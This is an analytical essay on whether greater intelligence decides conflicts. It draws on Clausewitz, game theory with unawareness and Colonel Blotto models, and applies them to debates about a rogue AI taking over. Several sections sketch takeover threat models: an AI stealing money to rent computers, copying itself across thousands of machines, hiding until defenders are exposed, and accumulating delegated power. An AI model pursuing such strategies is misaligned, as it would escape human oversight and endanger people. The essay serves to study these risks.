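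### Chance and friction in war

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made unpredictability central to the theory of war long before anyone studied chaos mathematically. In *On War* (1832), he argued that war, of all human activities, most resembles a game of cards. He used the word "friction" for everything that separates a real war from a war on paper. He compared a commander to a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey in a few hours, then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night. In war, fog stops one unit from seeing the enemy in time, and rain makes another arrive late. These problems are minor and ordinary, but together they ruin the plan.

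He still thought talent mattered. Because commanders could not rely on their plans, he wanted them to be able to grasp a confused situation at a glance and to have the determination to act on what they saw. On this account, friction makes detailed planning less valuable and improvisation more valuable. Whether that favours the smarter side depends on whether it also improvises better and how quickly it receives accurate reports.

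The historian Alan Beyerchen connected these ideas with modern mathematics in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity, and the Unpredictability of War* (1992). In a linear system, twice the cause has twice the effect, and an analyst can study the parts separately and add up the results. Beyerchen argued that war has neither property. Each side reacts to the other, so every action changes the situation for the next one, and a small event can have enormous consequences. He drew on an image from *On War* in which a theory of war hangs between three magnets, which stand for passion, chance and policy. A real pendulum swinging over three magnets moves erratically, and if it is released twice from almost the same point, it can follow very different paths.

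The image also helps separate the path of a war from its result. If the three magnets are equally strong, nobody can reliably predict which one the pendulum will come to rest near. If one magnet is far stronger than the others, the pendulum will end up there from almost any starting point, even though nobody can predict its route. Nonlinearity therefore makes the winner hard to predict when the sides are close in strength, but has much less effect when one side is far stronger. This does not establish whether that strength comes from intelligence or from resources. Resources alone do not determine who wins, since some states have won wars with far fewer soldiers and much less money than their opponents.

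### The AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare two imaginary companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and at least some parts of scientific discovery, but doubt that the AI-run company would have much of an advantage.

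Barak and Edelman's main reason is that greater intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. A sophisticated forecast is much better than a simple one over a few days or weeks, but both get worse over longer periods, until the sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. They cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and advises people to concentrate on questions of moderate difficulty, because simple rules are enough for easy questions and extra effort doesn't help with unpredictable ones.

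Long plans are also hard to check. A board of directors can test a ten-year strategy only by following it, unlike a bridge design, which engineers can test before anyone builds it. An AI that only advised human leaders would have to explain how each suggestion served some nearer goal, such as how selling at a loss would gain market share. An AI chief executive might propose something more like a queen sacrifice in chess, which only a huge tree of moves and replies can explain. Barak and Edelman think directors would be unwise to trust such a plan, because unexpected events would disrupt it long before it produced results.

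This is a good argument against elaborate ten-year schemes, but an attacker may not need one. It could break into a network and steal money this week, use the money to rent computers next week, and then choose its next step based on the results. Each step falls within the short horizon at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. The attacker would still need some foresight to avoid early steps that exposed it or left it with no way forward, but far less than a complete plan would require.

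Part of their case is also out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, had rarely succeeded outside games. Developers now use it to train agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Those tasks are still much shorter than a corporate or military strategy, which may take years.

Barak and Edelman also think that a planner with long-term goals would have to beat people who have AI tools of their own, rather than humanity as it is now, which is the usual comparison. Those tools might find flaws in software before the attacker did, or help to prove that a program has none.

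Chess gives this argument mixed support. The two authors say in a footnote that teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. But even a person with no chess skill is as strong as an engine if they play its moves. The argument therefore requires the defenders' tools to be nearly as good as the attacker, to stay loyal, and to be in use before the attack succeeds.

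### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their claim about long horizons with data from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which links Swedish army test scores to later careers. The army tested about 90% of men at age 18 or 19 and scored their cognitive ability from 1 to 9, with two points equal to roughly one standard deviation. The table gives the average score for several occupations.

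| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
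| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Doctors and lawyers, who mostly make medium-term decisions, score higher than the people who run companies and towns. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The army's scale could not record such a result directly, because its top score, 9, covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4% of men. But the basic observation still holds, because a profession drawn entirely from the top 0.1% would average 9, and the heads of the largest firms average only 6.7.

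In the same table, chief executives of larger firms have higher scores. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, found a similar pattern in the records of 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies. The typical head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% when this was combined with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Pay and company size rose almost linearly with these traits, but the traits explained little of the differences between executives. For every head of a large company, there were more than a hundred male managers who had a better combination of traits than the typical head but did not lead a large company during the study's seven years.

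Results like these are to be expected when a job requires several abilities at once. Few people are outstanding in all of them, so companies looking for the best mixture will often choose someone only moderately above average in each. A modest average score on one test therefore doesn't show that the ability it measures is useless in the job.

Income shows a clearer levelling-off. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that cognitive ability and wages were strongly related overall. But above €60,000 a year, average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. The researchers had expected a result like this because theories of social inequality give a large role to family background and to early success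 that leads to further success.

Together, these studies are good evidence that the cleverest people do not usually end up in charge. They are much weaker evidence that a cleverer person would do no better once in charge, since ambition, contacts and luck affect who gets the job. The studies also compare people only with one another. A difference of one or two standard deviations between people may matter little in running a company, but a gap much larger than any in the data could matter a great deal.

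Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that superior intelligence would help an AI to manipulate people. They compare it to persuading a dog to give up a bone. Dog owners manage this by training the dog over months rather than by outwitting it on the spot, and they also control its food. To influence people in the same way, an AI would need regular contact with them and control over something they want.

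### Positions that no strategy can win

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel bases his case on where each side starts. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at everything humans do. If it plays chess with only its king and pawns, he expects to beat it easily, although he is out of practice. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players build up economies and armies, he thinks a thirty-second head start would probably let great human players win consistently.

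Hoel then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation on Earth without dying, using whatever resources it starts with. He likens it to a StarCraft match in which the AI has a single drone and human bases already cover the map. He thinks no strategy can win this game consistently, and that a truly intelligent agent would know that.

Hoel is thus predicting that humanity would win. He also appeals to chaos, asking how an agent that can't predict next week's weather could conquer the planet. But this appeal conflicts with his prediction, because accidents can help the weaker side too. If chance decided most of the result, the lone drone would sometimes win. Hoel can be confident only because the resources in his example are so unequal.

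Gilbert and Wells propose measuring skill by how much an observer learns about the result from knowing who the player is. In chess, the observer learns only how good the player is, but in a war the observer also learns who has the factories and the soldiers. A war's result can therefore be highly predictable even if intelligence contributes almost nothing to it.

Games between chess masters and opponents with extra pieces confirm Hoel's claim that some positions are hopeless, though an engine later trained to play without its queen has shown that practice can narrow the gap. A commenter on the pinball post similarly argued that an average human given enough extra stones will beat any Go player, however intelligent. Another commenter replied that people are trying to give AI systems as many stones as they can.

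This reply challenges Hoel's starting position rather than his reasoning. His agent begins alone and with almost nothing, whereas companies and governments may give an AI money, accounts and authority because they find it useful. One reader of his essay thought this more likely than an AI breaking out of an underground box and conquering the world with a robot army. People would hand over one decision after another until they depended on AI as they now depend on electricity and could no longer take the decisions back. Humanity would then be in the hopeless position. This assumes that people give AI access faster than they build ways to withdraw it.

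Another reader answered the point about the weather by saying that a plan that works in any weather needs no forecast. Such plans usually take more resources. An army can move in the rain if it builds paved roads, and it can survive a bad week if it keeps reserves, but both require spare people and materials. The side with more resources can protect itself more in this way, and a side with very little may have to gamble. Software is a partial exception. An AI that put copies of itself on thousands of computers would not need to predict which ones its opponents would switch off, and each copy might take few resources to make once the AI had access.

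An agent in a losing position can also wait. It might gather resources or watch for a lucky break. Suppose each week carries an independent 1% chance of an event that leaves the defenders badly exposed. Over two years, the chance of at least one such event is about 65%. Even if luck decides whether an attack on a random day succeeds, an attacker who chooses the day can do much better than average.

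However, the attacker gains from waiting only if it stays hidden, recognises the opportunity and is ready to use it. The defenders may also grow stronger in the meantime, or replace the AI with a newer model for ordinary commercial reasons. The reader who made the point about the weather doubted that an AI would bother to conquer the world, since it could find a safe niche with less effort and risk.

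### Intelligence and power

In 2025 the journalist Timothy B. Lee combined several of these arguments in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He finds it plausible that AI will surpass human intelligence, but implausible that this would give it the power to kill everyone. In chess, both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. He argues that a rogue AI would know much less about its situation than a chess player does, and would start far behind governments and large companies.

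Lee also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Yet they expect a superintelligence to understand DNA well enough within a week to design new forms of life. Lee thinks that living things, like wars and elections, are too complex for this, and that even the smartest designer would need slow experiments. A defender of the book could reply that design is easier than predicting what evolution will produce, because a designer can choose parts that behave reliably. That may reduce the number of experiments, but the designer would still need a laboratory and time to find out which parts are reliable.

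Lee gives an example from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped to build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped to break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their ideas had an effect only because governments supplied uranium, radio stations and thousands of workers. The example is good evidence that intelligence needs resources, but it provides little evidence about a conflict between intelligence and resources, because these scientists were working for Roosevelt and Churchill, not trying to replace them.

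Lee's most practical suggestion is to run a copy of the chess engine one is facing and play its moves, which gives an even chance of winning. He expects rival companies to match any leading AI within months, so a rogue system would face humans advised by the second-best AI. Of all the proposals here, this comes closest to making the winner unpredictable, but it does so by closing the gap in skill, which would work as well in chess as in an open action space. If the second-best AI were much weaker, or if it sided with the best one, the gap would return.

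In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish more sharply between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Humans owe most of their power to technology rather than to better brains, since their brains are much like those of their distant ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to limit what AI systems can do in the world, however intelligent the systems are, and to give people AI tools that strengthen human control.

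They also made a testable prediction. They argued that in some tasks, such as forecasting elections and other events or persuading people to act against their own interests, trained people already come close to the best performance that chance allows, so AI will not do much better. If AI systems proved far better than expert teams at either task, the case for a low limit on what intelligence can achieve would be much weaker. If they did not, plans that depend on foreseeing how whole populations will behave would look less dangerous. That would give little reassurance about hacking, because an attacker finds out within seconds whether an attempt has worked and can immediately try another.

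## Games in which one side does not know all the possible actions

Both rival claims depend on actions that one side has never thought of, which standard game theory does not allow for. The British economist George Shackle objected in 1972 that game theory assumes each player knows everything that can happen, and so leaves out surprise, "the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, quotes this passage and tries to show that game theory can deal with surprise.

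In a Nash equilibrium, the most widely used concept in game theory, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, points out that this concept assumes common knowledge of every possible move, meaning that all players know the moves, know that the others know them, and so on. Theorists have long been able to model a player who doesn't know an opponent's payoffs, but their methods still assume the player knows the opponent's possible moves. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, give war as an example where this assumption fails, because a technology the enemy is unaware of can be critical.

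One way to model a conflict in which a player does not know all the possible actions is to write down several games. One game contains every action that is really possible. Each of the others describes the conflict as a player sees it, leaving out the actions that player has not thought of. Players choose sensibly in the game they believe they are playing, but the complete game determines what they get.

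Halpern and Rêgo's simplest example has two players. A can stop, which gives each of them 1, or pass the turn to B. B then chooses between an action that gives A 2 and B 3 and an action that gives A 0 and B 2. If A knows about both actions, she passes, because B will prefer 3 to 2. If she has never thought of B's better action, she expects to get 0 by passing, so she stops, and both players get less than they would have if she had passed. She may also stop if she knows about the action but doubts that B does. If she thinks B is unaware of it with probability *p*, her expected payoff from passing is 2(1 − *p*), which is less than 1 when *p* is above a half.

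### How unawareness differs from uncertainty

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, whereas a poker player who is uncertain about an opponent's cards can still list the hands the opponent might hold. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, call unawareness a lack of conception rather than just a lack of information. In an example from *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), a player who is unaware that her opponent has an extra move is also unaware of her own unawareness.

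Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2009) show in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* that being unaware of a possibility leads to different behaviour from giving it a probability of zero. In their example, a decision maker must choose between policy 0, which suits state 0 of the world, and policy 1, which suits state 1. An expert who can see the true state recommends one of the two. Both players lose 1 if the policy is wrong, and the expert loses a further 10 for a false recommendation. The decision maker takes it for granted that the world is in state 0, but the expert recommends policy 1.

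If the decision maker had thought of state 1 but given it a probability of zero, she can now change her mind. She reasons that the expert would hardly pay 10 to mislead her, so state 1 must be the true one, and she picks policy 1. If she has never conceived of state 1, she can't explain the recommendation this way, so she concludes that the expert has behaved irrationally and mistakenly sticks to policy 0. Heifetz and colleagues add that she might instead make up a false explanation, for example that the expert's interests are opposed to hers.

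A rule breach differs from an unconsidered action in the same way. Defenders who thought of an attack but dismissed it because a treaty forbade it can take it seriously as soon as a warning arrives, while those who never thought of it may decide that whoever warned them is confused or hostile.

Being unaware of an action also differs from being unable to take it. In another example from Heifetz and colleagues, two people want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but the Stravinsky lover would most like to hear Mozart in a distant town and needs the Bach lover's car to get there. If the Bach lover refuses to lend the car, the Stravinsky lover can work out why. Lending it would have led to an evening worth 2 to the Bach lover, who must therefore be hoping for the Bach concert, worth 3. The Stravinsky lover then goes to hear Bach too. But if the Mozart concert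 is in their own town and the Stravinsky lover has never heard of it, the Bach lover can just not mention it, and the Stravinsky lover can infer nothing from the silence. Similarly, a government can ask why its enemy has not used a weapon only if it knows about the weapon.

### A surprise that works once

In Schipper's first example, player 1 can do a job herself or delegate it to player 2. She knows of two actions he could take, and either would leave her better off than doing the job herself, so she delegates. But player 2 has a third action that she doesn't know about, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her a payoff of 0. He prefers it to the other two, so he takes it.

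Player 2's surprise worked because player 1 did not know the action was possible, but she learned of it when he used it. She now knows about all three actions. Whenever the same choice comes up again, she can foresee what player 2 will do, so she does the job herself instead of delegating.

Schipper therefore does not call the first round an equilibrium, even though both players chose sensibly given what they knew. Game theorists often think of an equilibrium as behaviour that could continue if the same people kept playing, but the first round changes player 1's whole picture of the game. Schipper distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds possibilities she had not conceived of. He calls a game self-confirming if playing it reveals no new actions to anyone. Repeated play always eventually leads to such a game, because his model has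 a finite number of actions and players never forget one they have discovered.

The proof does not mean that the surprises will end soon. An opponent with twenty hidden actions might use them one at a time and cause twenty surprises. The players also may not know everything once the surprises have stopped. In a second example from Schipper, player 1 also has a hidden action, which would lead to the best result for both players. She can use it only after a particular move by player 2. He has no reason to make that move, because he doesn't know what she could do next, so he never finds out. A long period without surprises is therefore weak evidence that each side knows what the other can do.

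Schipper's players care only about the current round. Players who look ahead have a reason to delay an action that their opponent has not thought of. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2020) shows this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 2 if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 3. Both know that they can defect, but each believes that the other will think of it only after seeing it done. A player who defects at once can therefore expect a total of 3, while one who waits until the last round can expect nine payments of 2 and one of 3, or 21 altogether. Both players cooperate for nine rounds, showing no sign that they plan to defect, and then defect in the tenth, so each ends up with 18.

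In the delegation example, player 1 loses one job and can still refuse the next request. If the loss had ruined her, discovering the third action would not have helped her. Only other people, such as allies who have not yet fought the same opponent, can learn from a surprise that ends the contest. How much opponents learned from a first surprise matters in judging the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru.

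How much a gap in awareness affects the result depends on whether a single round can decide the contest. In a contest of many small rounds, each surprise wins only one round, so the side that relies on surprises must keep finding new ones. If the first round decides everything, a single action that the other side has not considered may be enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares have this second kind of contest in mind when they argue that methods for controlling a superintelligence must work the first time.

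### Suspecting an action that nobody can name

People can guard against an action without knowing what it is. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, note that in the standard logical models of belief, a player cannot believe that she is unaware of something. They argue that she can still infer this by induction. Everyone she knows overlooks things, and she has overlooked things before, so she is probably overlooking something now.

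Halpern and Rêgo use a "virtual move" to represent a player's suspicion that the opponent has actions the player doesn't know about. It is a placeholder for whatever the opponent might do, along with the player's guess at what would follow. They compare it to a chess program that looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is.

The delegation example shows how a virtual move can change a decision. Suppose that doing the job herself is worth 2 to player 1, while delegating is worth 5 if player 2 does something she knows about and 0 if he does something else. If the probability of something else is *u*, delegating is worth 5(1 − *u*), so it is the better choice only if *u* is below 60%. She can work out this threshold without any idea of what the unknown action is. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that in a war, a side with such suspicions may be more willing to make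 peace.

Player 1 can also limit her exposure. If she divides the job into ten parts and hands them over one at a time, she loses only a tenth of the job to a surprise and is then on her guard. This works only if the parts are really separate. Giving a contractor access to one computer does not limit a company's exposure if the contractor can use it to get into all the others. Player 1 also cannot always decline the contest, for example when she is a country whose neighbour has already invaded.

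The hard part is estimating *u* and the size of the possible loss. Schipper takes the values of imagined outcomes as given and doesn't explain how players should estimate them. A very anxious player could use a virtual move to justify refusing every contest, while a confident one could set *u* close to zero and carry on as before. Experience with similar opponents helps, but players have the least of it when they face a new kind of opponent.

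Suspicion can also make a player bolder. Schipper discusses a game in which both players always receive the same payoff. One of them can stop, which gives each player 4, or continue along a route that seems to give each only 3. If he suspects that his partner has an unknown action that would benefit them both, he may continue in order to find out what it is, whereas suspecting that an enemy had an unknown action would be a reason to stop.

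### What one extra action is worth

If both sides know all the actions, we can use game theory to calculate how much an extra action is worth. In the game of matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Each player can avoid losing on average by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. The value of the game is the amount Row wins on average when both play as well as possible, which here is 0.

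If Row gains a third action that wins her 0.5 whatever Column does, she can guarantee 0.5 by always using it. Column can prevent her from winning more by continuing to choose heads or tails at random, so the value of the game rises to 0.5. If Column then gains an action that wins him 0.5 against all three of hers, he can guarantee 0.5 in the same way. Row can avoid losing more by choosing heads or tails at random, so the value falls to −0.5. The table shows Row's winnings in the final game.

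| Row's action | Heads | Tails | Column's new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Row's new action | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The action space grew at both steps, but the advantage went first to Row and then to Column. Even if the smarter side usually finds the better new actions, one discovery by its opponent can outweigh several of its own. How often that happens depends on how the two sides search for plans.

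Both of these new actions work without surprise. Row wins her 0.5 even if Column knows what she will do. Other actions lose most of their value once the opponent knows about them. Suppose Row's new action wins 1 against heads or tails but loses 1 against a guard, which Column has always been able to put up. Column loses 0.5 by guarding when Row plays heads or tails.

| Row's action | Heads | Tails | Guard |
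|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Row's new action | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If Column doesn't know about the new action, he sees no reason to guard, and Row wins 1 every time. Once he knows about it, his best strategy is to guard 40% of the time and otherwise choose heads or tails at random. Row's best strategy is then to use the new action only 20% of the time, and her average winnings fall to 0.2. Four-fifths of the action's value therefore came from secrecy. Row keeps the other fifth because Column must now sometimes guard in rounds when she doesn't attack.

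An observer predicting the result of this game would need to know what both players can do and what Column knows. The theory of games with unawareness assumes that the observer has this information. Halpern and Rêgo assume an "omniscient" modeller who understands the complete game, and Foo and Schipper note that their framework implies an objective set of rules. The theory therefore answers only part of Shackle's complaint, because it allows surprise only for the players and not for the theorist. Someone forecasting a real war can be surprised, as a player can, by actions they didn't know were possible.

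The models also leave out some accidents. Foo and Schipper allow players to take only actions they have in mind. They leave to future research cases such as a fighter pilot who presses the wrong button during a dogfight and never notices. The argument that openness makes the winner unpredictable relies partly on actions that either side might stumble on, so these models cannot yet test all of it.

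### Options that hurt their owner

Outside games like matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an extra action can hurt the player who has it, even if both players know about it. Feinberg describes a game in which Alice chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and each cell gives Alice's payoff followed by Bob's.

| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
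| *a*₂ | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| *a*₃ | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without the bottom row, Alice and Bob can settle on *a*₁ and *b*₂. Each gets 3, and neither could do better by switching. With the bottom row, Alice would switch to *a*₃, which would give her 4 and leave Bob with nothing. Bob can predict this, so he no longer chooses *b*₂. The only equilibrium left is *a*₂ and *b*₁, which gives each of them 2. Alice would be better off if she did not have the third action, or if she could give it up in a way that Bob could see.

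She does even worse if she wrongly believes that Bob has never thought of *a*₃. She then expects him to choose *b*₂ and plays *a*₃, hoping to get 4. But Bob knows about *a*₃ and knows that she thinks it is secret, so he chooses *b*₃. Alice gets 0, her lowest possible payoff, and Bob gets 1. Although both of them knew every action in the game, Alice lost because she was wrong about what Bob knew.

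A central idea in the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining and deterrence is that having fewer options can be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has good reason to believe it will stand and fight. If the soldiers then find boats further down the river, they gain an option and their threat to fight becomes less believable.

A side with a reputation for finding actions its opponents haven't considered may always have this problem. It can promise not to attack and give up every weapon they can name, but they can't be sure it has given up the ones they haven't thought of. They may therefore refuse agreements that would benefit both sides, or attack early while they still have more resources.

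## Two numerical models of a wider conflict

A conflict is wider when there are more places to fight or more plans to choose from. Game theorists have simple numerical models of both. The Colonel Blotto game shows how much a small army gains from extra fronts, and a contest of search shows how much a side gains from examining more plans than its opponent.

### Dividing an army among battlefields

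The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. Two commanders simultaneously divide their forces among several battlefields, without seeing each other's choices. The larger force at each battlefield wins it, and each commander tries to win as many battlefields as possible. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) points out that contests over patents, computer networks and American presidential elections have a similar structure.

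Suppose one army has 100 units and the other has 20. If there are five fields, the larger army can put 20 units in each and win them all, provided ties go to the larger army. If there are six, an even division leaves fewer than 17 units in each, and the smaller army can take any one field by sending all its troops there. The larger army could instead put 20 units in five fields and none in the sixth, but if it always left the same field empty, it would always lose that field. Both commanders therefore have to choose their allocations at random.

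In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010) studied what happens when two sides can add battlefields before they divide their forces. The smaller army adds battlefields if the armies are unequal enough. The larger one never does, because extra battlefields spread its troops more thinly and give the smaller army more chances to outnumber it somewhere.

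The size of the gain follows from a formula in *Errata* (Roberson, 2010), which corrects an earlier solution of the game. Let *n* be the number of fields and *r* the size of the smaller army divided by that of the larger. The smaller army's expected share of the fields is 2/*n* − 2/(*n*²*r*) when *r* is between 1/(*n* − 1) and 2/*n*, and *r*/2 when *r* is above 2/*n*. The table applies the formula to 20 units against 100.

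| Fields | Chance that the smaller army sends troops to a given field | Chance that the larger army puts 20 units there | Smaller army's expected share of the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | any | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 33% | 67% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 0% | 10% |

With six fields, the smaller army sends troops to a given field a third of the time, and the larger army has fewer than 20 units there a third of the time. When both happen, each side is equally likely to have sent more, so the smaller army wins the field with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 5.6%.

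With ten or more fields, the larger army is stretched so thin that the smaller one has an even chance of winning any field where it sends troops. But the smaller army can send troops to only a fifth of the fields, so its share stays at 10% however many more are added. The formula may also explain why Kovenock and colleagues found a threshold. If the smaller army had 60 units and there were already five fields, it would be past the point where adding fields helps.

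Extra fronts therefore never make the smaller army the favourite, because its share cannot exceed half the ratio of its size to the larger army's. The calculation assumes that commanders can divide their forces as finely as they like, and the game is harder to solve when troops come in whole units. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) solves that version for some combinations of forces and fields, including 20 units against 100 on ten fields, but not on six or eight.

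The larger side may also have a better option than spreading its troops. Kovenock and Roberson consider a contest in which one side can buy protection that covers every field at once, such as a new command centre. If the price does not rise with the number of fields, each extra field makes the protection better value. A software update that fixes the same flaw on every computer provides this kind of protection, but soldiers do not, because they cannot guard two bridges at once.

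### How many fields a side needs

Winning 10% of the fields may be worthless or may be enough, depending on how the war is decided. If the side with most of the fields wins the war, adding fronts doesn't help an army of 20 units, because an opponent with 100 units can spread them evenly and limit it to a fifth of the fields, however many there are.

The odds are very different if the attacker needs only one success, and this condition matters more than the number of fronts. Kovenock and Roberson give the example of terrorism, in which the defender may have to protect every target. Suppose there are 20 fields and the attacker sends all 20 units to one of them at random. The defender can match that force in only five fields, so the attacker wins at least 75% of the time. With more than ten fields, the attacker is the favourite despite having the smaller army.

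Luck also helps the smaller army. In another version of the game, a side's chance of taking a field equals its share of the troops there, so 2 units have one chance in six against 10. Each commander's best strategy is then to divide the troops evenly among fields of equal value. The army of 20 can expect to win 20/120 of the fields, or about 17%, whether there are two fields or two hundred. That is more than it could win in the game without luck, even with extra fields.

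### A test with students and tokens

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2009), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, tested both versions on 128 students at Purdue University. In each round, one student divided 200 tokens among eight boxes and an opponent divided 120. Each box paid its winner a small sum of money. Every student played 15 rounds in which the larger number of tokens won the box and 15 in which a player's chance of winning a box equaled their share of the tokens in it.

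In the version without luck, theory predicts that the poorer player will win 30% of the boxes, and the students in that position won 29%. Theory also predicts that the poorer player will leave any given box empty 40% of the time, and these students did often abandon some boxes to concentrate on others, a strategy the researchers call "guerilla warfare". The richer players usually put something in every box, as the theory predicts.

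In the version with luck, the poorer player should win 37.5% of the boxes, and students in that role won 36%. The best strategy is to put the same number of tokens in every box, 25 for the richer player and 15 for the poorer. The students' average allocations were close to this, but individual choices varied a lot. Students also tended to favour the boxes on the left, perhaps because most of them were used to reading from left to right.

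These results are good evidence that ordinary people can play Blotto nearly as well as the theory predicts, at least when they know the rules and can practise. They do not test the claim about extra fronts, because there were always eight boxes. A ninth box would not have helped a player with 120 tokens against 200, since at that ratio the expected share stops growing at four boxes.

### A small army that knows more

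An agent with few resources and superior search is the smaller army in the Blotto game. Its search might find new fronts, but the formula limits how much these help. The agent might gain more by finding out where the enemy's troops are.

Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf modelled this in *General Lotto Games with Scouts* (2024), which began with a problem the Dutch defence ministry brought them about drones that spot moving enemy troops. They used General Lotto, a looser version of Blotto in which each side's forces need only match its budget on average. One side has a chance *u* of seeing exactly how many troops its opponent has sent to a field before it commits its own. If it sees the number, it either matches it, which is enough to win in this model, or sends nobody and saves its troops for other fields.

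Without scouts, an army a fifth the size of its opponent wins a field 10% of the time. If it sees the enemy's troops a fifth of the time, it wins 20% of the time. Seeing them more often does not help, because matching the enemy unit for unit uses up the smaller army's troops after a fifth of the fields. The larger army can also respond by sending the same number of troops every time, which leaves the scouts nothing to discover.

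Scouting can make the weaker army the favourite when the armies are closer in size. An army with 80% of its opponent's strength that sees 40% of the enemy's deployments wins 60% of the time. By the same formula, an army with less than half its opponent's strength remains the underdog however much it sees.

Knowing which fields matter can help even more. In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019) gave only the smaller side this knowledge. It always helped, but with two fields it never made the smaller side the favourite. With three fields, it could do so in a General Lotto game.

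The effect is greatest when one of the three fields holds nearly all the value. The larger army has to guard all three, while the smaller one can send all its troops to the valuable one. With half as many troops as its opponent, the informed side can expect to win about two-thirds of the value, compared with a quarter if neither side knew which field mattered. With a fifth as many, it can expect about 30% instead of 10%. An army that small could give up as much as two-thirds of its troops to obtain the information and do no worse than without it. If all three fields had nearly the same value, the information would be worth almost nothing.

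Paarporn and colleagues also found that the informed side is never the favourite in this game if it has a third of its opponent's forces or less. To become the favourite, an agent that starts with a fifth would have to use its superior search in another way, such as to make its troops more effective. If a better plan made each of its 20 units as effective as five of the enemy's, the armies would be equal. Blotto cannot show how likely the agent is to find such a plan.

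### Searching for the best plan

A second kind of model deals with the search itself. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) studies research tournaments, in which companies compete for a prize for the best invention. The more research a company does, the better its best result is likely to be. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one unit of research produces nothing better than quality *x*, the chance that *z* units produce nothing better is *F*(*x*)^*z*. When all the companies draw from the same distribution, a company's chance of winning is its share of the total research.

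The same calculation can describe a conflict in which each side examines several plans and uses the best one. The numbers here are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many plans real opponents examine or how good those plans are. Suppose the smarter side examines 100 plans and its opponent examines 10, all drawn independently from the same distribution. If ties do not occur, each of the 110 plans is equally likely to be the best, so the smarter side holds the best plan with probability 100/110, or about 91%, whatever the distribution.

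A ratio of ten to one can arise without one side trying harder. In Fullerton and McAfee's model, a company whose research costs are a tenth of its rival's will choose to do ten times as much research. An agent that needs a tenth of its opponent's resources to think through a plan would end up in the position of the smarter side here.

The benefit of choosing from more plans depends on how plan quality is distributed. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 plans averages 100/101 and the best of 10 averages 10/11, a gap of about 0.08. The gap is small because ten plans usually include one close to the maximum, which leaves little room for improvement.

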